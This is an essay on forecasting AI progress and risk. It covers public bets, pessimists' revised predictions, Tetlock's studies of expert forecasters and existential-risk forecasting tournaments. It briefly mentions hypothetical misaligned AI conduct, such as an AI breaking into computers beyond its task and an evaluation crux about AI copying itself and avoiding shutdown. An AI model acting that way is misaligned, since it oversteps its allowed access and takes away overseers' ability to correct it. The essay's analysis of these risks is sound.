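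The proof is strong evidence that AI is becoming more capable sooner than most people expected, but it has much less to do with the pessimists' other claim, that such an AI will have the wrong goals. Snider accepts that powerful AI is now close but still thinks people shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. He says that pessimists had warned of a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities would spread to new areas while its good behavior didn't. Instead, he argues, Claude became a superhuman mathematician that a person could leave alone for weeks. It didn't persuade Alpöge to try an easier problem, and Snider knows of no attempt by Claude to break into a university's computers to look for someone else's proof. He hopes that an AI with that much skill and patience can do safety research.

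A reader answered that this depends on whether there is a solution for AI to find. If making a superintelligence safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, then the proof is excellent news. If lasting safety is impossible, then the proof only brings the end nearer, and a superhuman safety researcher will report that there is nothing to find. The two draw opposite conclusions from the same result because they started with different beliefs about the problem, so neither is moving the goalposts.

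Snider's evidence is one project, and he says he is relying partly on the absence of news to the contrary. But his question about the left turn is fair. If pessimists never said how capable an AI would be when the turn came, they can say of any well-behaved AI that it hasn't reached that point yet.

Mowshowitz headed one part of his post on the proof "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". For the book's central claim this is plainly correct. Nobody has built superintelligence, so we would expect to be alive today whether or not it would kill us. Survival starts to count once a pessimist gives a probability of disaster over some period. Suppose he thinks that when AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, the chance of catastrophe rises to one half a year, while an optimist puts it at one in fifty. After three years without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is

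$$\left(\frac{0.50}{0.98}\right)^3 \approx 0.13$$

or between seven and eight to one against the pessimist. Being alive in 2029 would then be quite reassuring. Yudkowsky wrote only that the threat may arrive in the "unpredictably immediate future". He may be right, but words like these don't tell an outsider when to start relaxing.

### Old misses and open revisions

Yudkowsky has made more definite forecasts, and several have failed. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected some of them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* because he wanted people who couldn't evaluate the arguments themselves to rely less on Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the danger. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he believed his small institute could build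 an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a small group might make a sudden leap to superintelligence without enormous amounts of computing power.

The first two forecasts had dates and were wrong. The third had no date, but today's leading systems have improved over many releases and come from large companies that spend vast sums on computing. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked out misses, so his list can't be used to calculate a success rate. Defenders objected that the earliest items came from a very young man whose views had since changed completely.

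Garfinkel's examples damage Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster more than they support the accusation that he moves the goalposts. Yudkowsky gave up the first two positions years before they came due. In the 1990s he thought that a superintelligent machine would naturally turn out good, and in 2008 he wrote a series of essays about how he had come to see this as a serious mistake. He revised this view openly, and doing so meant giving up the plan on which he had founded his institute. But Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly taken these misses into account when he asked people to trust his later, equally confident forecasts.

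Others have publicly become more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of the same name, Aaronson wrote that he should have reached his current position earlier and had needed "empirical reality" to bonk him over the head. He said the least he could do was update, having failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares. Pessimists have also publicly revised their views in the optimists' favor on timing, as the forecasters for the *AI 2027* scenario did when they published later dates.

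In a candid statement about the dispute over MIRI, a longtime reader who admired Yudkowsky's early essays wrote that in 2007 "we" thought nobody could safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form. A superintelligence could do it, but it would kill us first. By 2023, he wrote, people had learned that a properly trained language model could do it without killing anyone, at least so far. He didn't think this made AI safe, but he was disappointed that Yudkowsky's defenders had spent their time denying that anything had changed. He thought he probably had the same habit. He easily remembered changing his mind as a teenager, but in his forties he had trouble thinking of times he had done it in his twenties and thirties.

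## Bets with written terms and judges

Barnett and MIRI argued at length over what some old essays meant. People who bet on a prediction have to agree on its terms before they know the result, and many also name a judge.

### Five pictures for $100

In 2022 Scott Alexander was trying to make stained-glass pictures with DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. It often drew the right things but failed at *compositionality*, which here means putting them together as the description specifies. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A reader called Vitor thought he was being naive. Vitor believed such systems failed because they had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building an AI that can do everything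 people can.

In June 2022 Alexander and Vitor bet $100, on terms that Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces. Alexander would choose the best image generator available on June 1, 2025, and they would give it five prompts, ten times each. The prompts were: a library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder; a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat; a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail; an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick; and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct "in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. Because some generators refused to draw people, the two agreed that robots could replace the people in the prompts.

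These terms were easier to meet than they sound, because of the ten tries. Suppose a generator gets any given picture right only one time in ten. The chance that at least one of ten pictures is right is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

and the chance of managing that on three or more of the five prompts is about 0.77. (This treats the prompts as equally hard and the pictures as independent.) A system that botched nine pictures out of ten would probably have won Alexander his $100.

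In September 2022, three months into the bet, Alexander announced that he had won. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he credited Google's Imagen with the cat, the llama and the basketball. The farmer in the basketball picture was a robot, which Alexander counted as a farmer partly because it had a little hat. He argued that the switch to robots had made the prompt harder and that Imagen deserved some leniency. Yet in the same post he refused to credit DALL-E 2 with a farmer who stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it. He told readers all this, so he wasn't hiding a change of standard. But Alexander, the optimist in the bet, was the first to stretch the terms, reading them strictly for the system that had failed and generously for the one that would win him the bet.

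Alexander's readers objected. Edwin Chen of Surge, which employs people to label data for AI developers, had his professional raters judge the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander accepted the score of one out of five and agreed to wait.

Other people now expected him to win early. The 85 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance that Chen would be satisfied that year at 90 percent, and Alexander reports 62 percent from prediction markets. In January 2024 Chen's team checked Midjourney and DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 did better, with two out of five, but still didn't put the key in the raven's mouth. Some commenters on the markets responded by insulting Chen. The forecasters had made the same mistake as Alexander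 by assuming that a judge would be as easily pleased as they were, though one miss at 90 percent doesn't make someone a bad forecaster.

In Alexander's judgment, a later version of Imagen got three of the five scenes right in December 2024. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet run to its deadline. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first try. Gwern decided that the basketball counted as red in a picture with a yellow tint, and agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander also conceded that the raters had been right about the earlier systems, which had gotten some scenes right by coincidence.

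### What Marcus granted

Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He granted that Alexander had won the bet and that image generators had improved. But he accused Alexander of a *motte-and-bailey* argument, in which someone proves a modest claim and then claims victory on a much bigger one. In Marcus's view, Alexander had won a bet that AI would draw some particular pictures and then claimed that it had mastered compositionality.

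Marcus was right about this. Alexander opens his post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the 2022 terms don't mention mastery, and in September 2022 he had explicitly declined to claim that Imagen had mastered it. He also used the result to support a much wider view, that what people call real understanding is only the matching of deeper patterns, and five pictures are not enough evidence for that.

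The pictures do count against Vitor, though. He had said the failures showed something fundamental that such systems lack, and he had accepted the five prompts as a fair way to test this. Marcus hadn't accepted that test, and he called the bet "stupid". A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out to him that Alexander was settling his bet with Vitor and didn't have to answer Marcus. The same pictures can be a serious setback for one skeptic and a minor one for another, depending on what each had agreed to.

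Marcus discounted the result mainly because of possible contamination. The prompts had been public for three years, and a developer can train a system on any known problem. The objection wasn't new, since he had already said in his 2022 essay that particular prompts matter less than the general kind of failure. New scenes of similar difficulty can test for contamination, and Marcus tried one himself. He asked GPT-4o for a scientist in a nightclub, carrying a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, and it got the picture right. The reader who had defended Alexander tried altered versions of two pictures that Marcus had complained about in 2022, a stack of colored blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, and reported that both came out well. Three pictures are a small sample, but they make it unlikely that contamination explains the whole improvement.

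GPT-4o did much worse when Marcus made the scenes harder. He asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Alexander had combined the fox, lipstick, basketball, raven and key in one picture and added a newspaper with a headline, and GPT-4o couldn't get that quite right either.

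Both men knew that the system broke down as scenes got more complicated. Marcus took this as a sign that it could handle some kinds of scene but hadn't mastered compositionality in general. Alexander compared the system to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, and he expected the problem to go away once AI could plan a picture and check it in stages.

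A wrong picture doesn't show which of them is right, because a system can understand a request and still draw badly. The reader who tested the blocks gave the example of watches, which image generators tend to draw at ten past ten whatever time the prompt gives. When he asked ChatGPT to write code for a diagram of a watch at 3:20, it got the hands wrong but didn't put them at ten past ten. The accompanying text suggested that the code was meant to show the right time. He concluded that ChatGPT had trouble with drawing, not comprehension.

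Marcus ended by offering Alexander a new bet. He had found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models.

That prediction has a year left to run, and it needs a definition of "easy". If a generator gets 99 percent of difficult prompts right, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one failure, so a patient critic will nearly always have a picture to post. Marcus's own search suggests a better standard. At one prompt a minute, finding six failures in an hour means a failure rate of 10 percent. To test the image generators of 2026 fairly, people would have to agree beforehand on the time limit, the difficulty of the scenes and who judges the pictures. Without that agreement, a screenshot of a three-headed bear, right or wrong, is very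 weak evidence of whether Marcus's prediction is holding up.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus had already made a much more ambitious bet about AI in general with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, dated December 30, 2024, listed ten tasks, and Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks.

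Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new movie, answering questions about a new novel, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Others require professional skill, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases or writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three are at the top of human ability. AI would have to write Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

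These three tasks may well decide the bet, because there are only seven others and AI can't reach eight without at least one of them. A reader told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal, since such feats go beyond what most people mean by AGI. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* seem to have agreed, giving Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. On a companion question, forecasters were 99 percent confident that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030.

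Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet was worth taking for him only if he thought his chance of winning was above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Marcus could have thought Brundage 90 percent likely to win and still found the bet worth taking. The two later added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the loser will give up only the choice of charity.

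Unlike Alexander and Vitor, Marcus and Brundage wrote down what a result would mean. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so if Marcus loses, he can't easily say that the tasks were never a good test. But they didn't say what success on seven would mean, or what people should conclude if AI does everything on the list except win literary prizes.

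The two men have to agree on the judges, who have broad discretion under the terms. The judges may take months, consult anyone they like, and decide how general a system has to be. They can also credit AI with a task that nobody has attempted, if they think a system could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This keeps Marcus from winning merely because no company had an AI write obituaries, but it also means the judges may have to rule on hypothetical results.

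Even people who write their own terms can have trouble applying them. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster discusses their January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Some months later AI clearly seemed to have done so, but the case was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

Marcus and Brundage have revised one of the tasks, which originally required AI to take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and put them into a form that a computer can check. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had devised the task. Marcus and Brundage then narrowed it to proofs that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, or that need only a limited, still unspecified, number of extra pages to get there. AI now has to succeed on 20 papers out of 20. That is still strict,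 since a system with a 95 percent chance on each paper would pass only about 36 percent of the time. But they revised the task the way a justified revision should be made, because they announced the change, gave the reason, and made it in AI's favor with the consent of Marcus, who had bet against AI.

The judges have not yet ruled, so the available counts come from Marcus, who has an interest in the outcome. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he predicted early in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

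"Approximately zero" is a strangely vague figure for a list of ten tasks, and Marcus didn't go through them one by one. It has also become harder to defend since. In November GPT-6.2 Astra did well on the third ARC benchmark, whose games are small but resemble the video-game task. The Riemann proof was a discovery of the highest rank, though Marcus can argue that it involved too much human help. Neither result clearly completes a task, but an outsider should still wait for the judges or a task-by-task count before accepting Marcus's figure.

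The same essay makes a good case against an optimist, Elon Musk. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. On August 31, 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus accused him of quietly pushing back the date. The later forecast differs in excluding physical work, but the same person made both, both have dates, and Musk made the second without mentioning that the first had failed. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply.

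### Two people who lost ground early

In April 2022, three years before Matthew Barnett accused Yudkowsky and Soares of telling unfalsifiable stories, he and Besiroglu offered to bet that AI would not become powerful soon. Someone had written that there was a better than 30 percent chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years, which they thought was much too high. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, and the two bet that no more than one would be met by 2026, at even odds, or by 2030, at three to one in their favor. The milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score above 90 percent on a set of mathematics problems called MATH, a training run costing $1 billion, and a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Two people accepted, one for each date.

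Within months a new system did far better on MATH than before. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50 percent, but he said he mainly concluded that MATH was "surprisingly easy", not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. People accuse skeptics of saying exactly this, but Barnett had a real reason. He had finally downloaded the problems and found that many required only plugging numbers into a formula, and that the low score people had quoted as the previous record came from a version of GPT-2, which was already old. Anyone can check these facts, but he could have checked them before he bet, and he admitted he was embarrassed about it. Someone betting against him offered to replace MATH with something harder. Barnett declined, saying he had been careless the first time and didn't want to do the work of finding a substitute.

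Barnett conceded and paid in March 2023, almost three years early. He wrote that even if he ended up winning, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December. In a retrospective, Barnett said he had been wrong to think nearly all the milestones were difficult, and that his own reasoning shocked him. He still defended his view of the milestone involving a dishwasher.

A reader then argued that Barnett should accept the three-to-seven-year forecast because he had bet against it and lost. Barnett refused, because he saw a big gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the world. He had said the same when he first offered the bet, so he didn't invent this reason after losing. He did move his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047 over two years. The reader wrongly treated the bet as a test of the original claim. Critics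 had complained from the start that it wasn't one, since a person can give dangerous AI a 30 percent chance without thinking that two of the seven milestones are more likely than not.

Barnett was on the optimistic side of another bet at the time. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT his labor economics midterm from the fall of 2022, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise, and bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on five of his six latest midterms by January 30, 2029. Caplan would do the grading, which gave him a conflict of interest, so Barnett could appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok. According to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

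About three months after ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's midterm, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan explained that he first suspected his blog post with the exam and answers had made it into GPT-4's training data. Friends who knew the field told him it hadn't. He then checked by giving GPT-4 the midterm from an entirely new course, which had no earlier exams. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he compared himself to doubting Thomas after touching the wounds and reported that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class.

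Caplan did almost everything one could ask of a skeptic. He said that base rates had failed him, he raised the possibility of contamination, and he tested it on new questions when he could have left it as an excuse. He didn't concede after the first A, however, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. That figure is reasonable. If an AI has a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam, its chance of getting at least five out of six is

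$$6(0.9)^5(0.1) + (0.9)^6 \approx 0.89$$

which leaves Caplan 11 percent. He had changed his mind and kept the bet open, and there is nothing inconsistent in that. Anyone who looked only at whether he had paid would have missed that he had been persuaded.

### Betting on the end of the world

Caplan also has a bet with Yudkowsky, who couldn't collect on a doomsday prediction after the world ended, so Caplan, the optimist, paid first. Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he sent Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the earth, which is a very clear criterion. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he reports that Greg Colbourn later accepted similar terms, with $250 against $500.

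Caplan described his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet on interest rates. At 5.5 percent a year above inflation, money doubles in 13 years, so Caplan could have had his $200 without betting. At 2 percent, the $100 would grow to about $129, and the deal would make financial sense for Yudkowsky only if he thought the chance of disaster by 2030 was above roughly 35 percent. But people will accept bad odds on $100 for other reasons. Yudkowsky had Caplan announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's amazing record of winning bets to keep the world from being destroyed. If everyone is alive in 2030, Yudkowsky will owe the money, but nobody will be able to tell from the bet how surprised he should be.

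### Writing down what a win would mean

Another bettor wagered $500 with Michael Vassar that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2026, with Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any dispute. According to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Vassar asked the bettor how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating".

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky each gave a probability that AI would win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8 percent and Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. They staked no money, but in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent.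 He wrote that a silver medal would not change his views in these ways. He also listed questions about which he would learn little from a gold medal, such as whether progress is smooth in fields where many people are already working.

Christiano also worked out how much credit each of them should get. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would produce a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. If AI didn't win gold, the ratio would favor Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. By this calculation, someone who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A reader objected that this was far too much, because neither man had thought very hard about the Olympiad, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the calculation to a footnote.

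Systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, and Christiano had separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent. A former Olympiad medalist had warned him in the comments that gold would be much easier, since in some years specialized programs could solve the other five problems mechanically. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued only about whether AI would be "good at Olympiad mathematics", each could now claim to have been right.

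Written terms stopped that argument, as they stopped Alexander from collecting in 2022. They can settle whether something happened, even when a judge has to rule on a detail like the color of a basketball. People can usually still dispute what the event shows, because bettors pick events that are easy to check, and those are rarely the things they disagree about. Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a cleaner test of their deeper disagreement and hadn't found one that would resolve in time. After the medals, one reader admitted losing track of which underlying views had led to the bet. Christiano had at least written down his numbers, so anyone can ask whether he has moved to 40 percent, but Yudkowsky had not said what he would conclude if AI failed.

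## Scored forecasts and how experts explain their misses

Long before Christiano wrote down how a gold medal should change his views, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts for similar commitments and checked whether they kept them. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), Tetlock traced his interest to the 1980s, when liberals were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Then Gorbachev rose to power, the Soviet Union collapsed, and political advisers on both sides came up with bizarre rationalizations for their wrong predictions.

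### What Tetlock's experts did with bad news

In *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), Tetlock reported on experts' predictions about several political situations, including predictions made in 1988 about the fate of the Soviet Union. He interviewed the experts again once the outcomes were known. Those who had been 80 percent confident were right only about half the time.

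Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers a much larger study, in which 284 experts made forecasts over nearly twenty years. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining, and the expert divided ten points among them. The experts barely beat a "chimp" that gave each outcome one chance in three. They did much better than Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules that assume the recent past will continue. *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, from Knowledge at Wharton, quotes his main finding that when experts were 90 percent confident of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time.

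Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their misses. He called an argument by which an expert keeps a theory after its prediction fails a *belief-system defense*. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, lists seven. An expert might use them like this:

1. The forecast never got a fair test. "I said the reforms would work if the government carried them out, and it didn't."
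2. An unlikely shock got in the way. "Nobody could have foreseen the assassination."
3. It nearly happened. "The Communist Party would still be in power if the coup of August 1991 had gone a little better."
4. It will happen later. "Quebec hasn't left Canada yet."
5. Nobody can predict these things. "Politics is too chaotic for forecasts."
6. It was the right mistake. "Overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it."
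7. It was bad luck. "I said 80 percent, and this was the other 20."

Any of these defenses can be true, and Tetlock didn't treat them as fallacies. The coup might have succeeded, and an honest forecaster who says 80 percent will be wrong one time in five and can then use the seventh defense. Bryan Caplan's suspicion that GPT-4 had seen his exam was a version of the first, and he was right to test it. Risk pessimists can always use the sixth, because a false alarm is much better than extinction. That may be a good reason to have sounded the alarm, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

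Experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed these defenses more than those whose forecasts had come true, which is unsurprising, since people who were right have nothing to excuse. Their uneven use of the defenses is more revealing. Many said that their own predictions had nearly come true, but Collins reports that almost nobody made the same allowance for a rival. An expert who thinks history depended on a few drunken plotters in Moscow should also suspect that some of his own successes were lucky.

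Tetlock got his best-known result by sorting experts by how they think. *Hedgehogs* know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while *foxes* know many smaller things, distrust grand theories and tolerate contradictions. Foxes forecast better and relied less on the defenses. The experts' beliefs mattered less. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that left-right ideology made no significant difference, and that optimism about human potential was only weakly related to accuracy. Famous experts did somewhat worse than obscure ones.

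Tetlock checked whether the hedgehogs' excuses were better by changing the scoring to give partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but according to LeCompte only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. Hedgehogs also complained that the questions covered too short a period to reveal the great trends they had identified. Collins answers that they had identified different trends, and only a few could be right. The same answer applies to AI, where some people say that current methods will eventually stall and others that they will eventually kill everyone.

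However, expertise can improve some long-range forecasts. Tetlock asked some questions in 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes.

### How far they should have moved

To find out whether experts learned from their misses, Tetlock needed to know how much each should have changed their mind. He asked them how confident they were in their own understanding of a situation, how likely an outcome was if they were right, and how likely it was if their main rivals were right. From these answers, he could work out how much an expert's confidence in that understanding should rise or fall once the outcome was known.

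Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident in her theory, which gives the ruling party a 90 percent chance of staying in power. The rival theory gives it 30 percent. If the party falls, her confidence in her theory should drop to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36$$

If it survives, she should raise her estimate to about 92 percent. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, foxes made 59 percent of the required change and hedgehogs 19 percent. In this example, a fox would fall from 80 percent to about 54 percent, and a hedgehog only to about 72 percent. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

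After a correct forecast, foxes made 60 percent of the required change and hedgehogs 80 percent. So foxes were sluggish about all news, good or bad, while hedgehogs were sluggish mainly about bad news. By her own probabilities, the expert in the example has a 78 percent chance of being right about the ruling party. If she updates like a hedgehog, she can expect to end up, on average, about six points more confident than she started:

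$$0.78 \times 0.80 \times 12.3 - 0.22 \times 0.19 \times 43.6 \approx 5.9$$

For a fox, the same sum is very close to zero. In measurements of real people, hedgehogs make the same error as the pessimist who raises her estimate after incidents but won't lower it after a quiet period. A hedgehog who forecasts for long enough can become steadily more confident in a theory that is predicting poorly.

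The experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as less accurate than they were. Hedgehogs did this more. Laboratory experiments have found similar hindsight bias. People who misstate their old views aren't necessarily lying, and someone who sincerely remembers expecting the result won't notice that he needs an excuse. One hedgehog suggested to Tetlock that such forgetting might be useful because it unclutters the mind.

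These findings suggest that frequent excuses are a sign of an inaccurate forecaster, but only a rough one, because the comparison is between groups and even the foxes were much less accurate than statistical models. Collins also points out that the experts were filling in a survey, probably often without much thought, and had nothing serious at stake. Someone who has built a career on a view of AI has much more to lose by conceding, and may also have thought about it for much longer.

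### The 2016 survey

Tetlock found that the average forecast of the hedgehogs, his more stubborn experts, was more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme mistakes partly canceled out. The average answer of AI researchers may likewise be more accurate than most of their individual answers.

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, and Levermore (2023) scored the median answers to 32 of them. For each task, researchers had given the number of years until AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being able to do it. Levermore used the *Brier score*, which averages the squared distance between each forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$ (1 if it happened, 0 if not):

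$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They had expected AI to accomplish about nine of the tasks by then, and Levermore judged that it had accomplished ten. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

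The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace, but their score is little evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 31 percent chance, the share that happened, would also have scored about 0.21. That comparison is hard on the researchers, because such a person would have needed to know the share in advance and Levermore's method rounded most of the researchers' forecasts down to 10 percent. Still, only three of the seven tasks they had given roughly even odds happened. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

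Levermore published this on March 1, 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. The researchers had given AI a 10 percent chance of generating and proving top mathematical theorems within ten years, and a 50 percent chance within fifty. A grader in late 2026 would have to decide whether the year's proofs meet that description, given how much people helped. We can't infer from the 2023 score how a forecaster will do after the pace of AI progress changes, and Levermore cautioned that short-term accuracy may be weak evidence of long-term accuracy.

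### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more direct attempt to compare people who worry about catastrophe with people who don't. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on various risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) reported that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The participants spent months arguing and had incentives to persuade one another, but the two groups hardly converged.

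The tournament also asked about the next few years. In 2025 the institute scored those answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The following table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
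| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four tests are not independent, since a general speedup in AI would raise all four scores together. If they were, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to one. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only between two and four. The true ratio is presumably somewhere in between, which favors the experts on the speed of AI progress.

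Across all the near-term questions, which included subjects other than AI, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, and no clear relation between a person's accuracy and how worried they were about existential risk. The experts, who were the more worried group, did better on the AI questions, but those questions were about capability. Their accuracy there doesn't show that they are right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict that AI will soon win medals and still be wrong about what goals it will have.

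The superforecasters' misses also complicate Tetlock's lesson. LeCompte explains that hedgehogs did worse largely because they predicted too much change, while foxes more often expected modest change or none. Expecting little change works well in politics, where most governments survive most years, but it has led to errors in forecasts about AI since 2022. An outsider who picked the most fox-like forecasters would have chosen people who probably handled their mistakes well but were further off about AI than the specialists.

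### Looking for a question that would change minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and some skeptical of it, for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents design a test of their disagreement together. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptical participants, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for *cruxes*, questions that would have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

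One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides, or one percentage point out of twenty. Most of the other cruxes were expected to close less of it. Neither side moved much toward the other during the project.

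Even an alarming discovery can be expected to do little to bring the two sides together. People can't expect their own forecasts to rise or fall on average, so a crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the sides disagree about how likely the event is, and each expects the other to be surprised. Suppose the concerned side thinks a warning sign has a 50 percent chance of appearing, and would raise its forecast from 20 percent to 24 if it did and lower it to 16 if it didn't. The skeptics give the sign a 10 percent chance, and would raise their forecast from 0.12 percent to 1 if it appeared and lower it to about 0.02 if it didn't. By the concerned side's odds, the skeptics will end at 0.5 percent on average, which narrows the gap by only 0.4 percentage points. By the skeptics' odds, the concerned side will fall to 16.8 percent on average, which narrows it by 3.2 points. Each side expects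 the other to move closer, but not far enough to agree.

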